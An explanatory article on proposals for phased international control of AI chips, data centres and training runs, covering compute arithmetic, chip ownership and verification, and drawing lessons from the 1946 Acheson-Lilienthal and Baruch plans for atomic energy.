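# Phased international control of AI compute: chips, data centres and training runs

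## AI compute and who controls it today

Phased international control of AI compute is the proposal that states and companies should gradually hand over control of the hardware behind artificial intelligence to a body that states create by agreement. The hardware consists of AI chips, processors specialised for the arithmetic of AI, and the data centres that house them. The proposal also covers training runs, the long computing jobs in which those chips produce an AI model. Specialists use "compute" to mean both the computing power available for AI and the amount of calculation a job uses.

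As of December 2026, no international authority controls AI compute. Companies own most of the chips, and national governments set the legal limits on what companies may sell, buy or run.

### From a design to a data centre

Nvidia is the best-known designer of AI chips, and Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese company Huawei also design their own. Most of these firms have no chip factories and send their designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC's plants, most of them in Taiwan, make nearly all of the world's AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI. TSMC depends on machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to etch features smaller than a virus onto silicon, and only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes them.

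An AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory close beside it, and this memory is the most expensive part of the chip. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of it and ship it to TSMC, which joins memory and processor in one package. Huawei relies on a separate manufacturing chain because American export controls restrict its access to TSMC. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, measured in computing power.

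A finished package goes into a server, alongside processors, memory and networking equipment. One widely used Nvidia server holds 72 AI chips. Fast cables and switches join many servers into a cluster, a group of chips that can work on one job, and the data centre around it supplies electricity and cooling. A single chip draws about 1,000 watts, as much as a microwave oven, so the largest sites need as much power as a city. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they share an owner or operator and stand within roughly 10 kilometres of one another. By that definition, the largest known site is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, where the computing equipment of Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI draws 1,246 megawatts. The largest in March 2025, an earlier Colossus, needed about 300 megawatts for its 200,000 chips, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

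### Training, inference and the arithmetic of compute

AI chips are used mainly for training and inference. In a training run, thousands of chips spend weeks or months adjusting the numbers inside a model until it performs well. Inference is running a finished model to answer requests or do work. Most AI chips can do either, and an owner can switch them between the two without changing the hardware or the building. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, divided its computing power roughly evenly in 2025 between inference and research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, most of its research and development computing went to experiments, and a smaller part went to the final training runs that produced its released models. A rule that applied only to large final runs would therefore not cover most of a developer's computing.

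The size of a run is the number of calculations it performs. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with fractions, and a chip's speed is its FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The total for a job comes from a simple product:

total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × share of the time well used × seconds

The third term is there because chips never sustain their top speed. They wait for data from memory or from one another, and some break down. Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak of 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s when it works with 8-bit numbers, the format that Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres takes as standard for large training runs. Suppose that 100,000 H100s run for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, and that they achieve 35 percent of their peak, a figure chosen here only for illustration:

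100,000 × (1.979 × 10^15) × 0.35 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP

That is close to the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI (now part of SpaceX). Grok 4's training run was the largest known at the time of the estimate.

More of one factor can make up for less of another, which matters to anyone who wants to limit total compute. A tenth as many chips could finish the same job in 900 days, and Colossus 2 could finish it in about six days if its chips spent the same share of their time on useful work. Developers have increased several factors at once. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an estimate that about 40 percent of past growth in training compute came from using more chips, 33 percent from longer runs and 27 percent from better chips. Together these have multiplied the compute used to train leading language models about fivefold a year since 2020,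 according to figures in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). A stock of chips is counted as the number of H100s that would have the same total peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e.

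The H100e is based on a chip's specified peak speed, and it suits training better than inference, because inference speed depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips, which the H100e ignores. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian-language account of Epoch AI's work, reports that Nvidia's newer GB300 has a calculated inference capacity eight times that of the older H200, a far wider gap than their peak speeds suggest. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the combined peak speed of all AI chips ever sold grew 2.6-fold, while their capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold. The 4.6-fold figure is less certain, since a GB300 reached only about half its calculated throughput in a trial with a real model. But an authority that counted only in H100e would still underrate the newest chips for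 inference, which is what many of them are used for.

### The world's stock and its owners

Epoch AI estimates that chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. The number of physical chips sold was also about 20 million, because older, weaker chips and newer, stronger ones balanced out. If the stock has kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it passed 30 million H100e in mid-2026 and is now near 50 million, but this is an extrapolation. The detailed breakdowns by owner stop at the end of 2025.

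Ownership is concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, as Epoch AI calculates. Google alone had about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the total, most of it in chips of its own design, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The five largest known data centres all belong to American companies:

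| Data centre | Owner | Computing power (H100e) | Power of computing equipment (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 676 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 |

The company that owns a chip is often not the one that uses it. OpenAI uses the data centre at Abilene and Anthropic uses the one at New Carlisle, and both companies rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies. The rental terms are often secret, so outsiders may not know who is using a data centre or how much of it they use. Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025 give OpenAI 1.7 million H100e, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's main AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These add up to about 6 million, well under half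 of the chips then running. Much of the rest serves other cloud customers or is used to choose the advertisements and posts that people see on Google's and Meta's services.

Customs and production records suggest that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI. Other counts for China range from 5 to 14 percent of the world's stock, partly because they measure different things. Chinese companies legally own just over 5 percent. That figure leaves out chips they rent in other countries and smuggled chips, which Epoch AI puts at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e through 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and arrives at about 2.8 million H100e, but warns that the true number could be far from it. Before an agreement could give each country a quota, negotiators would have to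 decide whether a chip located in Malaysia, owned by an American company and rented by a Chinese one counts toward the quota of Malaysia, the United States or China.

Governments own few of these chips but have legal power over every link in the supply chain. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, though since January 2026 it has considered licences case by case for chips up to the level of the H200 (IFP, *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer*, 2026). It and several allies also restrict exports of chipmaking machines. Some governments impose duties on developers who train models with more than a set amount of compute. These rules are all national, so each government can change its own without the others' agreement. Because of the geography, any transfer of control to an international body would come first from American companies and the American government.

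### The case for an authority, and against

The argument for international rules starts with the dangers of advanced AI, which cross borders. The dangers listed in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) include that AI could make weapons of mass destruction easier to build and that people could lose control of it. A state that holds back alone may fall behind its rivals, so it will accept limits only if it can check that others keep to them. Chips are the obvious thing to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking them from the factory onward, because few companies make them and a hidden data centre may be hard to find.

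Both papers are about verification, meaning ways for one party to confirm that another is obeying the rules. Neither proposes that an international body should own or run the hardware. The case for a stronger authority is that an inspector who finds a forbidden training run can report it, but a body that licenses training runs or holds the chips could prevent it.

Opponents also fear that extra power. Baker and colleagues accept that even verification could expose trade and state secrets, slow innovation and concentrate information and power, and they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. The risk of concentrating information and power would be much greater if an international body held the chips themselves. Controls could also reach too far, since most AI chips do ordinary commercial work. Baker and colleagues would limit oversight to uses of thousands of chips over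 several months. Even a limit that inspectors can check may be the wrong one, because proof that a run stayed below some number of FLOP does not prove that the resulting model is safe.

Scher and Thiergart concede that, at least for a time, the United States could govern the most advanced AI by domestic law, without an international authority, if it kept its lead through strict export controls and very strong protection of its models against theft. China's small share of compute gives this option some support, but smuggling weakens the export controls it relies on. Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggled compute, 660,000 H100e, would be about a third of all China's compute. Domestic law would also give other countries no say in what American companies build.

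Those who want an international authority over AI compute can hardly create it all at once, because much of what it would need does not exist yet. Inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately, but Scher and Thiergart judged in late 2024 that most other methods needed years of research. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade monitoring devices in or beside the chips until engineers make substantial progress, but that staff interviews and whistleblower protection would need little preparation. There is also no full list of the chips and data centres to be controlled. Epoch AI's public database of data centres, which draws on satellite images, permits and company statements, covers an estimated 46 percent of the world's working AI compute, though the true share could be anywhere from 30 to 79 percent.

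The parties also need time to build trust. A government would take an enormous risk if it surrendered its chips before its rival had even declared where its own were. Plans for a phased transfer therefore divide it into stages, each with its own handover of information, rights or property. The parties must establish that certain conditions have been met before each new stage begins. The drawback of moving slowly is that the stock of computing power grows quickly in the meantime. At 2.6-fold growth a year, a two-year first stage would end with nearly seven times as much computing power to supervise as at the start.

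## What "control" can mean: reporting, inspection, licensing, custody and ownership

A phased plan has to specify what passes to the authority at each stage, which could be information about chips, a right to enter data centres, a power to refuse training runs, or the chips themselves. Diplomats faced a similar choice over uranium. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) defined accounting, inspection, supervision, management and licensing as separate safeguards, and noted that an agency could manage a plant without owning it. With some regrouping, the list gives five degrees of control over AI compute.

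### Five degrees of control

Reporting means that states must regularly tell the authority certain facts about an input, such as how many chips they have, where the chips are and who holds them. A state loses only the right to keep those facts to itself. To cheat, it has to leave chips off the list or misdescribe a computing job, and keep its figures consistent across declarations. The UN Atomic Energy Commission considered such accounts thorough only if someone independent also watched the measurements and tested the scales, which makes accounting part of inspection.

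Inspection gives the authority's staff the right to enter sites, examine equipment and records, and search for undeclared sites. States and companies lose the right to keep outsiders out and will probably lose some secrets, but they still decide what to build and run. An evader now has to deceive inspectors on site, for instance by disguising a forbidden training run as ordinary work, or move the work to a site the inspectors do not know about.

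Licensing makes it unlawful for a state or company to begin an activity until the authority permits it. How much control this gives depends on the terms of the licence, which may require reports, inspections or an approved design. An evader can lie in the application, break the conditions or operate without a licence. An unlicensed training run is riskier for the evader than the same run would be under inspection alone, because investigators who find it do not have to show what it was for.

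Under custody, the authority physically holds or operates the input, but someone else still owns it. The UN commission recommended that the agency store and handle enriched nuclear fuel in transit without necessarily owning it. In a data centre under custody, the authority's operators would run the machines and companies would send them jobs. The owner gives up possession and everyday decisions but can keep the rental income. An evader can no longer rely on false paperwork alone and must corrupt the operators, steal chips, seize the building or use chips that never entered custody.

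Ownership transfers the legal title as well. The former owner can no longer sell, scrap or reclaim the input, and the authority decides who may use it. Cheating involves much the same physical acts as under custody, but it is harder to excuse. A government that takes chips back from a custodian can claim to be recovering national property, which it cannot do if the authority owns them.

The five degrees of control, from reporting to ownership, do not always grow stronger in that order. An authority that owned every AI chip but leased them out without conditions would know less about their use than one that owned none but inspected every site. The table applies the five degrees to the main inputs. A training run is an activity, so custody of a run can only mean that the authority carries it out, and ownership can only mean that it also owns the resulting model.

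| Degree | AI chip | Data centre | Training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | The holder declares its serial number and location | The operator declares the address, power supply and number of chips | The developer declares the planned FLOP and the dates |
| Inspection | Inspectors compare the chip with the declaration | Inspectors enter, count chips and measure power use | Inspectors check the records and repeat parts of the job |
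| Licensing | Nobody may sell or move it without a permit | Nobody may build or operate a large site without a permit | Nobody may start a run above a threshold without approval |
| Custody | The authority stores it or keeps it in a site it runs | The authority's staff operate the site for its owner | The authority carries out the run for the developer |
| Ownership | The authority buys it and may lease it out | The authority owns the building and equipment | The authority commissions the run and owns the model |

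Most current proposals stop well short of ownership. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, seven include a register of chip locations, and four require an authority's approval before certain training runs. Its list of policies does not include international ownership of chips. Only one plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would gather chips into monitored facilities. It would let nobody keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together anywhere else. Companies could still own the chips, but inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to them, which puts the plan somewhere between inspection and custody.

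Koopmanschap and Barten also distinguish three ways a violator could get enough compute: misusing chips at a monitored site, diverting new chips before they reach one, or using chips that are already hidden. Custody makes misuse much harder, and taking custody of chips at the factory would make diversion harder too. Neither custody nor ownership would stop a violator from using chips hidden before the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that if dangerous AI comes to need less compute, the search for hidden chips will be the first part of enforcement to fail.

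### The 1946 case against relying on inspection

The best-known argument for going as far as ownership is in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which the US government released in March 1946, seven months after the bombing of Hiroshima. Dean Acheson of the State Department led the committee responsible for the report. A board of consultants under David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency, worked out the plan, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as the main author (Summerscales, 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*).

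The consultants began by looking for a way to make inspection work, and concluded unanimously that it could not provide security by itself. Their reasoning can be set out as six premises:

1. Peaceful and military work on atomic energy are largely the same. A country that mines uranium and runs reactors does many of the same things whether it wants electricity or bombs.
2. If nations may lawfully do this work and have only promised not to make bombs, the difference between lawful and unlawful work is often one of purpose. Inspectors cannot see a purpose, so other nations must trust the promise.
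3. The atomic bomb is especially dangerous as a surprise weapon. A nation that doubts its rival's promise therefore has a strong reason to start a secret programme of its own, and rivalry between lawful national programmes keeps such doubts alive.
4. No single checkpoint is reliable enough, so inspectors must cover every step from the mine to the weapon. One estimate was that a single diffusion plant, a factory that enriches uranium, would need 300 of them. They would have to check people as well as instruments, and keep track of where scientists worked.
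5. An agency that only inspects will fall behind the technology. Its staff cannot look for a method they have never heard of, and the experts who could keep it up to date will not want to spend their careers on policing and auditing.
6. Large numbers of foreign inspectors, with special privileges and access to industrial secrets, will cause resentment. Their work is a standing challenge to the good faith of the country they inspect, and disputes over obstruction or bribery are bound to follow.

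The consultants concluded that inspection could not protect nations that kept their promises as long as governments, or companies under them, could lawfully produce the material for bombs. They called inspection a vital component of any system, but objected to using it as the main safeguard over national programmes that otherwise continued unchanged.

Some of these premises have weakened with time. The number of inspectors and the friction they cause depend on the available instruments, and Summerscales describes how satellites, seismic monitoring and air sampling later let states observe one another's nuclear activities from a distance. For AI, Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argues that with certain preparations, the secrecy and cost problems of inspecting large-scale training would be no worse than those nuclear arms control has already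 managed. But those preparations are a lot to require. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on mechanisms, such as on-chip meters and cryptographic proof that a training run obeyed the rules, that are not yet good enough.

The premise about purpose is harder to avoid, and it fits AI chips well because the same chip can answer customers or train a forbidden model. A limit stated in FLOP removes part of the difficulty. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, so an inspector has to establish how large a run was but not why the developer wanted it. The inspector must still tell training from inference and detect whether a developer has split one large run into several that look small.

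### The Atomic Development Authority

The remedy proposed in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* was to give an international body, the Atomic Development Authority, the exclusive right to do dangerous work. A nation that opened a uranium mine would then break the rules by mining, whatever it meant to do with the ore. The report called this a "red light". Other governments could respond at once, without waiting for evidence of a bomb, and inspectors would have the easier task of finding operations that should not exist.

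The consultants counted an activity as dangerous if it helped to solve one of the main problems of making a weapon: getting the raw material, turning it into plutonium or enriched uranium, and building the bomb itself. In these fields the Authority would act as owner and operator. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* gives it the following work:

- It would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, survey the world for new ones, and run the mines and refineries.
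- It would build, own and operate the plants that enriched uranium and the reactors that produced plutonium.
- It would do its own research, including research on atomic explosives, so that no government knew more about new dangers than it did.

Nations and companies would keep the safer activities, such as medical research, small reactors and some power stations. The Authority would license the reactors, approve their designs and lease them "denatured" fuel, which the consultants believed nobody could use in a bomb without a large and visible effort to purify it. The lease would give the Authority's engineers a right of entry, and they would combine inspection with technical advice. If the Authority suspected secret work elsewhere, it might present its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the state concerned to admit inspectors. The plan used nearly every degree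 of control, with ownership for the dangerous activities and licensing and inspection for the safer ones.

No arrangement could stop a government from seizing the nuclear plants on its own territory. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* therefore proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among nations, so that a state that seized its share would gain no lead over the others. It estimated that such a state would then need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect a war, and it treated this delay as a large part of the protection. The seizure of a data centre would probably give other states much less warning, because whoever seized it with its power supply and staff intact could start a new training run almost immediately.

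The red light depends more on the Authority's exclusive right to do the dangerous work than on its title to the property. If the law lets nobody but the authority hold more than a few chips, a private hoard is a violation no matter who owns the chips in the official data centres. The 16-chip limit proposed by Scher and colleagues has this effect without any transfer of title. But 16 H100s cost only about $500,000 in 2025, and a great many ordinary businesses and universities could afford more than that. The rule would therefore restrict far more organisations than there were uranium mines.

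### Objections to ownership

Governments objected first to the loss of sovereignty. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN commission, presented a revised version of the plan in June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, quotes the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko, who called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" and said it would lead to interference in states' internal affairs. He objected to inspection too, saying in July 1946 that the proposed inspections were incompatible with sovereignty. Baruch answered in October that every treaty limits sovereignty and that states accept the limits freely for their common advantage. The Soviet Union later offered periodic inspections of declared plants but refused to have inspectors permanently in the country. Replacing ownership with strict inspection would not have been enough to win Soviet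 agreement.

Wu reports that American mining companies also lobbied Baruch against international ownership, and one executive warned of trouble over wages and management. Much uranium was a by-product of other mining, which made it hard to define what the Authority would own. Baruch instead proposed "dominion" over raw materials, a vaguer term that let arrangements vary from place to place. By December 1946 the UN commission no longer considered international ownership of mines mandatory.

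The consultants left open how to compensate the owners. Based on the 2025 price of 16 H100s, buying the 20 million H100-equivalents that AI chip designers had sold by the end of that year would cost about $625 billion, excluding buildings and power supplies. This is a crude estimate, since old chips have lost value and newer ones give more computing power for the money. Licensing or custody would avoid the purchase, although owners might still demand payment for lost business.

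*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* warns that a complete international monopoly of atomic energy "would be hard to live under" and might lose public support, so it leaves much to nations and companies. The consultants still expected the monopoly to own about half of any large atomic power industry, because the safer reactors needed fuel from the dangerous ones. In 1947 the UN commission tried to limit the danger of such concentrated power by describing the agency as a trustee for the member states. The treaty would closely restrict what the trustee could do with its property and settle the principles for distributing plants and stockpiles among countries. An owner of the world's AI chips would need at least as many restrictions, because it could decide which companies, armies and scientists had access to advanced AI.

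Nuclear history seems to offer another objection to international ownership. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments founded in 1957, mainly regulates and inspects, and does not own the world's nuclear material. Summerscales calls it a weaker version of the Atomic Development Authority and considers its limited role more realistic, partly because uranium had turned out to be much more common than experts believed in 1946. States accepted the IAEA, and it still operates.

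Its record does not prove the consultants wrong, however. Summerscales also reports that France, India and Pakistan received help with peaceful nuclear energy and later built weapons, the kind of conversion the consultants feared. Nobody can say whether an owning authority would have prevented this, since none ever existed. The 1946 plan failed most clearly in its technical forecasts. The consultants misjudged the supply of uranium. They also relied on denatured fuel to make national power stations safe, and Wu notes that 25 years later nobody had shown that denaturing worked in practice.

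A compute authority would depend on similar forecasts. AI chips come from a few factories today, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider it infeasible to build a secret factory for the most advanced ones, now and probably for some years. If that changed, an authority that had bought every chip from the known factories would still own a great deal of hardware, but it would no longer control the whole supply.

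### What counts as international control

Control is international only if states create an authority by agreement and that authority holds its own powers over the inputs, which no single government can withdraw at will.

A national export rule can have worldwide reach without being international control. American restrictions on advanced chips affect buyers in many countries, but the United States writes the rules, grants the licences and can change either by itself. The same restrictions could support an international agreement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a pact whose members would promise not to use their best chips for excessively risky training runs, and would restrict other countries' access to such chips. Although the promise would be international, the controls would remain national unless the members also gave a common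 body the power to grant or refuse access.

A council of two powers is harder to classify. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the checks. Two states are enough for an international body, but how much control they transfer to it depends on whether it could act against the wishes of one of them, for example by inspecting a Chinese or American data centre over that government's objection. If each government could block any action on its own territory, the two would be coordinating national controls and would have transferred very little. Countries outside the council could be subject to its rules without having any vote on them.

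A standards body has no control if it only publishes advice on how to test models or measure training runs. It cannot demand a declaration, enter a site or refuse a licence, even if many governments follow its advice. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) describes an agency with somewhat more power. The agency would agree limits on computation with its member states, and the states would give those limits legal force at home. AI hardware would report its use directly to the agency, giving it its own reporting power, but governments would keep the power to permit or forbid a training run.

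## The order of the steps in the atomic energy plans, 1945 to 1949

The plan for an Atomic Development Authority described a finished system. In March 1946 the United States had the only atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union was working to build its own. Reaching a world in which no nation owned a bomb would take years, and in the meantime each side would have to make concessions without being sure what it would get in return.

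Section IV of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* divides the steps in the transition to international control into two groups. Some steps must come in a particular order for the plan to work at all. The order of the rest is negotiable, because many different orders lead to a working system and the choice among them affects only whether nations will accept it.

### What had to come first, and what diplomats could settle

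The consultants gave only one major task a required place in the order. The Authority first had to find the world's uranium and thorium and bring them under control, since no later safeguard would mean much if a nation could keep a private supply of ore. Starting there would also raise the hardest practical problems early. The Authority would have to organise a reliable and affordable geological survey, gain access to national territory, and set up its own research. The charter could soften this step by limiting, in the early years, how far the Authority could change the amount of ore each country held.

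Almost everything else was negotiable. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* lists the American assets that negotiators would have to schedule:

- the country's supplies of raw material
- the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made the explosive material for bombs
- the stockpile of finished bombs
- the stockpile of explosive material that nobody had yet denatured
- the bomb laboratory and plant at Los Alamos

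Some of these activities would have to stop, some would pass to the Authority, and others would continue while the Authority built counterparts abroad. The consultants did not insist on finishing the work on raw materials first, and these changes could happen alongside it or later. They suggested that the Authority might at first need an interim system for recording the output of the American production plants. This would have given other countries an early view of the American programme, but the consultants mentioned it only in passing.

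They also described two ways to write a schedule into the charter. One was to set a date, so that a certain transfer could not happen until some number of years had passed. The weakness of this method is that the date arrives whether or not the other side has behaved well. The other was to set a condition, such as requiring the Authority to certify that it had satisfactory control of raw materials before it took on other functions. This method is weak because someone has to decide whether the condition has been met.

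Before the Authority entered a field, it would need everything that the member nations knew about that field, including secrets and practical know-how, early enough to plan. The order of the Authority's functions therefore also determined the slowest rate at which the United States could release its secrets. If the Authority began weapons research only at a late stage, the details of bomb design could stay secret until then.

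Some disclosure had to come before a treaty, because foreign delegates could not judge a plan they did not understand. The consultants estimated how much from a December 1945 study, in which seven scientists had sorted the secrets of the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, into three classes: those to release at once, those to release eventually, and those to keep as long as there was no effective international control. The delegates would need many facts that were already public or in the first class, about a third of the items in the second, and nothing from the third.

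These first disclosures could not be undone, and the consultants admitted that they might help a nation acting in bad faith. They thought the theory might save a rival a year or so, or no time at all. They accepted the risk because they expected the American monopoly to fade within five to twenty years anyway. If the plan collapsed halfway, the United States would still have plants, stockpiles and skilled people on its own soil, and its advantage would depend on those more than on other countries' ignorance.

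### Reluctant authors

The consultants thought their task was to design a system that worked, and they had not intended to write about the stages of the transition to it. Their first draft said little about the transition except that a survey of raw materials must come first, according to Wu, whose study draws on the official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission. Acheson's committee, to which they reported, told them to add a section on stages.

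Three of its members pressed hardest: Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, his colleague James Conant, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home after the war and relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept large forces. Bush argued that if international control arrived in a single step, the Soviet Union would immediately become the stronger military power.

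Acheson had a different reason. He saw the first stage as a test of whether other nations would keep to the system. If they showed bad faith, there would be no second stage. He also expected crises with Moscow over unrelated matters, any of which could end the plan partway through, and he did not want the United States to have lost its lead by then.

The committee disagreed about how much detail to include. Groves wanted the stages to be as explicit as possible, so that Americans could see where they would stand if someone double-crossed them. Bush wanted them clear enough to make the plan acceptable, but he and Acheson thought the fine details should be left to the American negotiator.

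The consultants were unhappy with the request. They were realistic about the Soviet Union and agreed that the change must be orderly, but they considered it bad tactics to write distrust of other nations into the plan. They also feared that a schedule drawn up in Washington would prejudice foreign governments against it, and would have preferred to work out the stages during the negotiations. They wrote the section because someone else would have written it if they had refused, and they kept it general.

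The resulting compromise left open the most difficult question, which was when the United States should stop making bombs. Acheson's letter to the Secretary of State, which accompanied the plan, explained that the country would have to stop at some stage, but did not have to do so when it proposed the plan or when the Authority began work.

### Five plans and their first steps

The idea of stages was older than Acheson's committee. In September 1945, Secretary of War Henry Stimson suggested approaching Moscow directly with an offer to stop all work on bombs if the Soviet Union did the same. His proposal would have placed limits on weapons near the beginning of the process. President Truman's cabinet was unenthusiastic and mostly discussed sharing secrets, which about 70 percent of the public opposed in polls that month. This account comes from the US Department of Energy's online history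 of the Manhattan Project.

Bush wrote the first staged plan in November 1945, at the request of Secretary of State James Byrnes. All nations would begin by opening their research laboratories to foreign scientists, and a new United Nations agency would spread scientific information. If that went well, they would set up international inspection and gradually exchange information about raw materials and plants, ending with the most secret practical know-how. In the final stage the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses.

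Byrnes asked what the country should do with its bombs in the meantime. In *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, Bush and Groves tentatively suggested that the United States go on making explosive material. At a suitable point in the talks, it could announce that it would store the material as bars instead of assembling it into bombs. Inspectors could confirm this once a workable international inspection system existed. The only disadvantage to the United States would be some delay if it ever decided to use the material in weapons. The concession was small and easy to reverse, but it would have given other countries something of military value well before the final stage.

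In December, State Department officials under Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky turned Bush's paper into an official plan. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that they made one important change, which allowed the parties to start the next stage before completing the last one. Overlapping stages make it harder for one side to hold up the whole process over a single unfinished task. They also undermine the test Acheson had in mind, because a state can receive the benefits of the second stage while still falling short in the first.

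The overlap was dropped. The American, British and Canadian leaders had declared in November that the work should proceed in separate stages, each successful enough to give the world confidence before the next began. Byrnes left key passages on stages out of the proposal he presented in Moscow in December. Truman was upset, and Byrnes had to put them back. Wu reports that the Soviet government accepted the clause on stages mainly in exchange for a close link between the new UN Atomic Energy Commission and the Security Council, where it had a veto. The clause then went into the commission's mandate. Read literally, it governed the commission's own work, but Baruch later cited it as the basis for handing over atomic energy in stages.

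Baruch presented his version of the Acheson-Lilienthal plan on 14 June 1946, and Gromyko replied five days later. The table compares the five plans.

| Plan | First step | What the United States gives up, and when | What opens the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush, November 1945 | Exchange of basic science, with laboratories open to foreigners | Practical know-how in the second stage, bombs in the last | Satisfactory progress in the stage before |
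| Cohen-Pasvolsky, December 1945 | As in Bush's plan | As in Bush's plan | The parties may start it before the last stage is complete |
| Acheson-Lilienthal, March 1946 | Control of raw materials | Some theory during the talks; plants, stockpiles and bombs on a schedule still to be negotiated | A date or condition in the charter, perhaps certified by the Authority |
| Baruch, June 1946 | A survey of raw materials | More information after ratification, plants as each stage requires, bombs once controls work | The sequence in the charter |
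| Gromyko, June 1946 | A treaty banning atomic weapons | All bombs, within three months of the treaty taking effect | No condition for starting controls; the parties consider them after the ban |

Bush's plan could begin with visits by scientists because it relied on information and inspection. The consultants' plan had to begin with ore because their Authority was to own or manage the dangerous parts of the industry. The order of the steps therefore depends on the kind of control the parties want at the end. Until negotiators agree on that, they cannot treat any first step as a purely technical necessity.

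Baruch added almost nothing to the consultants' account of the stages. Wu finds very little in his speech, or in the American memoranda that followed, about how the stages related to American security. Baruch promised that the United States would yield control of its atomic activities "to the extent required by each stage". In one of the memoranda, the United States proposed that the charter state when and on what conditions atomic weapons would become illegal, but neither of the first two memoranda gave a time for disposing of existing weapons. According to a N.Z. Press Association report on the day of the speech, Baruch intended the United States to stop making bombs only after adequate controls were in place.

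### Why the first step cost Moscow more than Washington

A survey of the world's uranium looks even-handed, since every country would have to admit the surveyors. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* obliges all members to share what they know about raw materials. Both the United States and the Soviet Union had something to lose from this, but they were protecting very different things. The United States was secretly trying to monopolise the world's high-grade uranium.

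The American bomb had been public knowledge since Hiroshima. An official account of how it worked was in print, and Oak Ridge and Hanford were well known. A survey of ore would not affect American strength, which lay in bombs and plants. The Soviet Union had no bombs, and much of its protection came from outsiders not knowing how far its programme had got or how much uranium it had. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, called these two unknowns the only cards in the Soviet hand. He thought the United States was asking to see both at once before deciding whether to go on with the game.

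The information would have been especially useful to Washington because a survey would have shown whether the Soviet Union had only low-grade ore and lacked the techniques to exploit it quickly. Groves and others believed this, and it was one of the main reasons they expected the American monopoly to last. A survey would also have sent foreigners across a closed country whose leaders considered such access dangerous in itself.

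If the process had stopped after this first stage, the United States would have lost very little. It would still have had its bombs, its plants and most of its secrets, along with a map of Soviet uranium. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". In his speech, Baruch emphasised his demand to abolish the formal veto in atomic matters, but a country that gives up its main assets last can end the process at any earlier point, without a vote, by not taking the next step.

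"Hidden veto" describes the effect of the order and does not show that this effect was intended. The consultants had a technical reason for starting with raw materials, and they had it before Acheson's committee asked them to think about American security. Their plan also left room for a fairer exchange, because American activities could enter the schedule alongside the work on ore. The charter could have paired the survey with a halt in bomb assembly, along the lines of Bush and Groves's offer, or with international accounting of the output of Oak Ridge and Hanford. Neither step would have interfered with the survey, and both fell within the part of the order that was open to negotiation. Baruch did not propose either in exchange for the survey.

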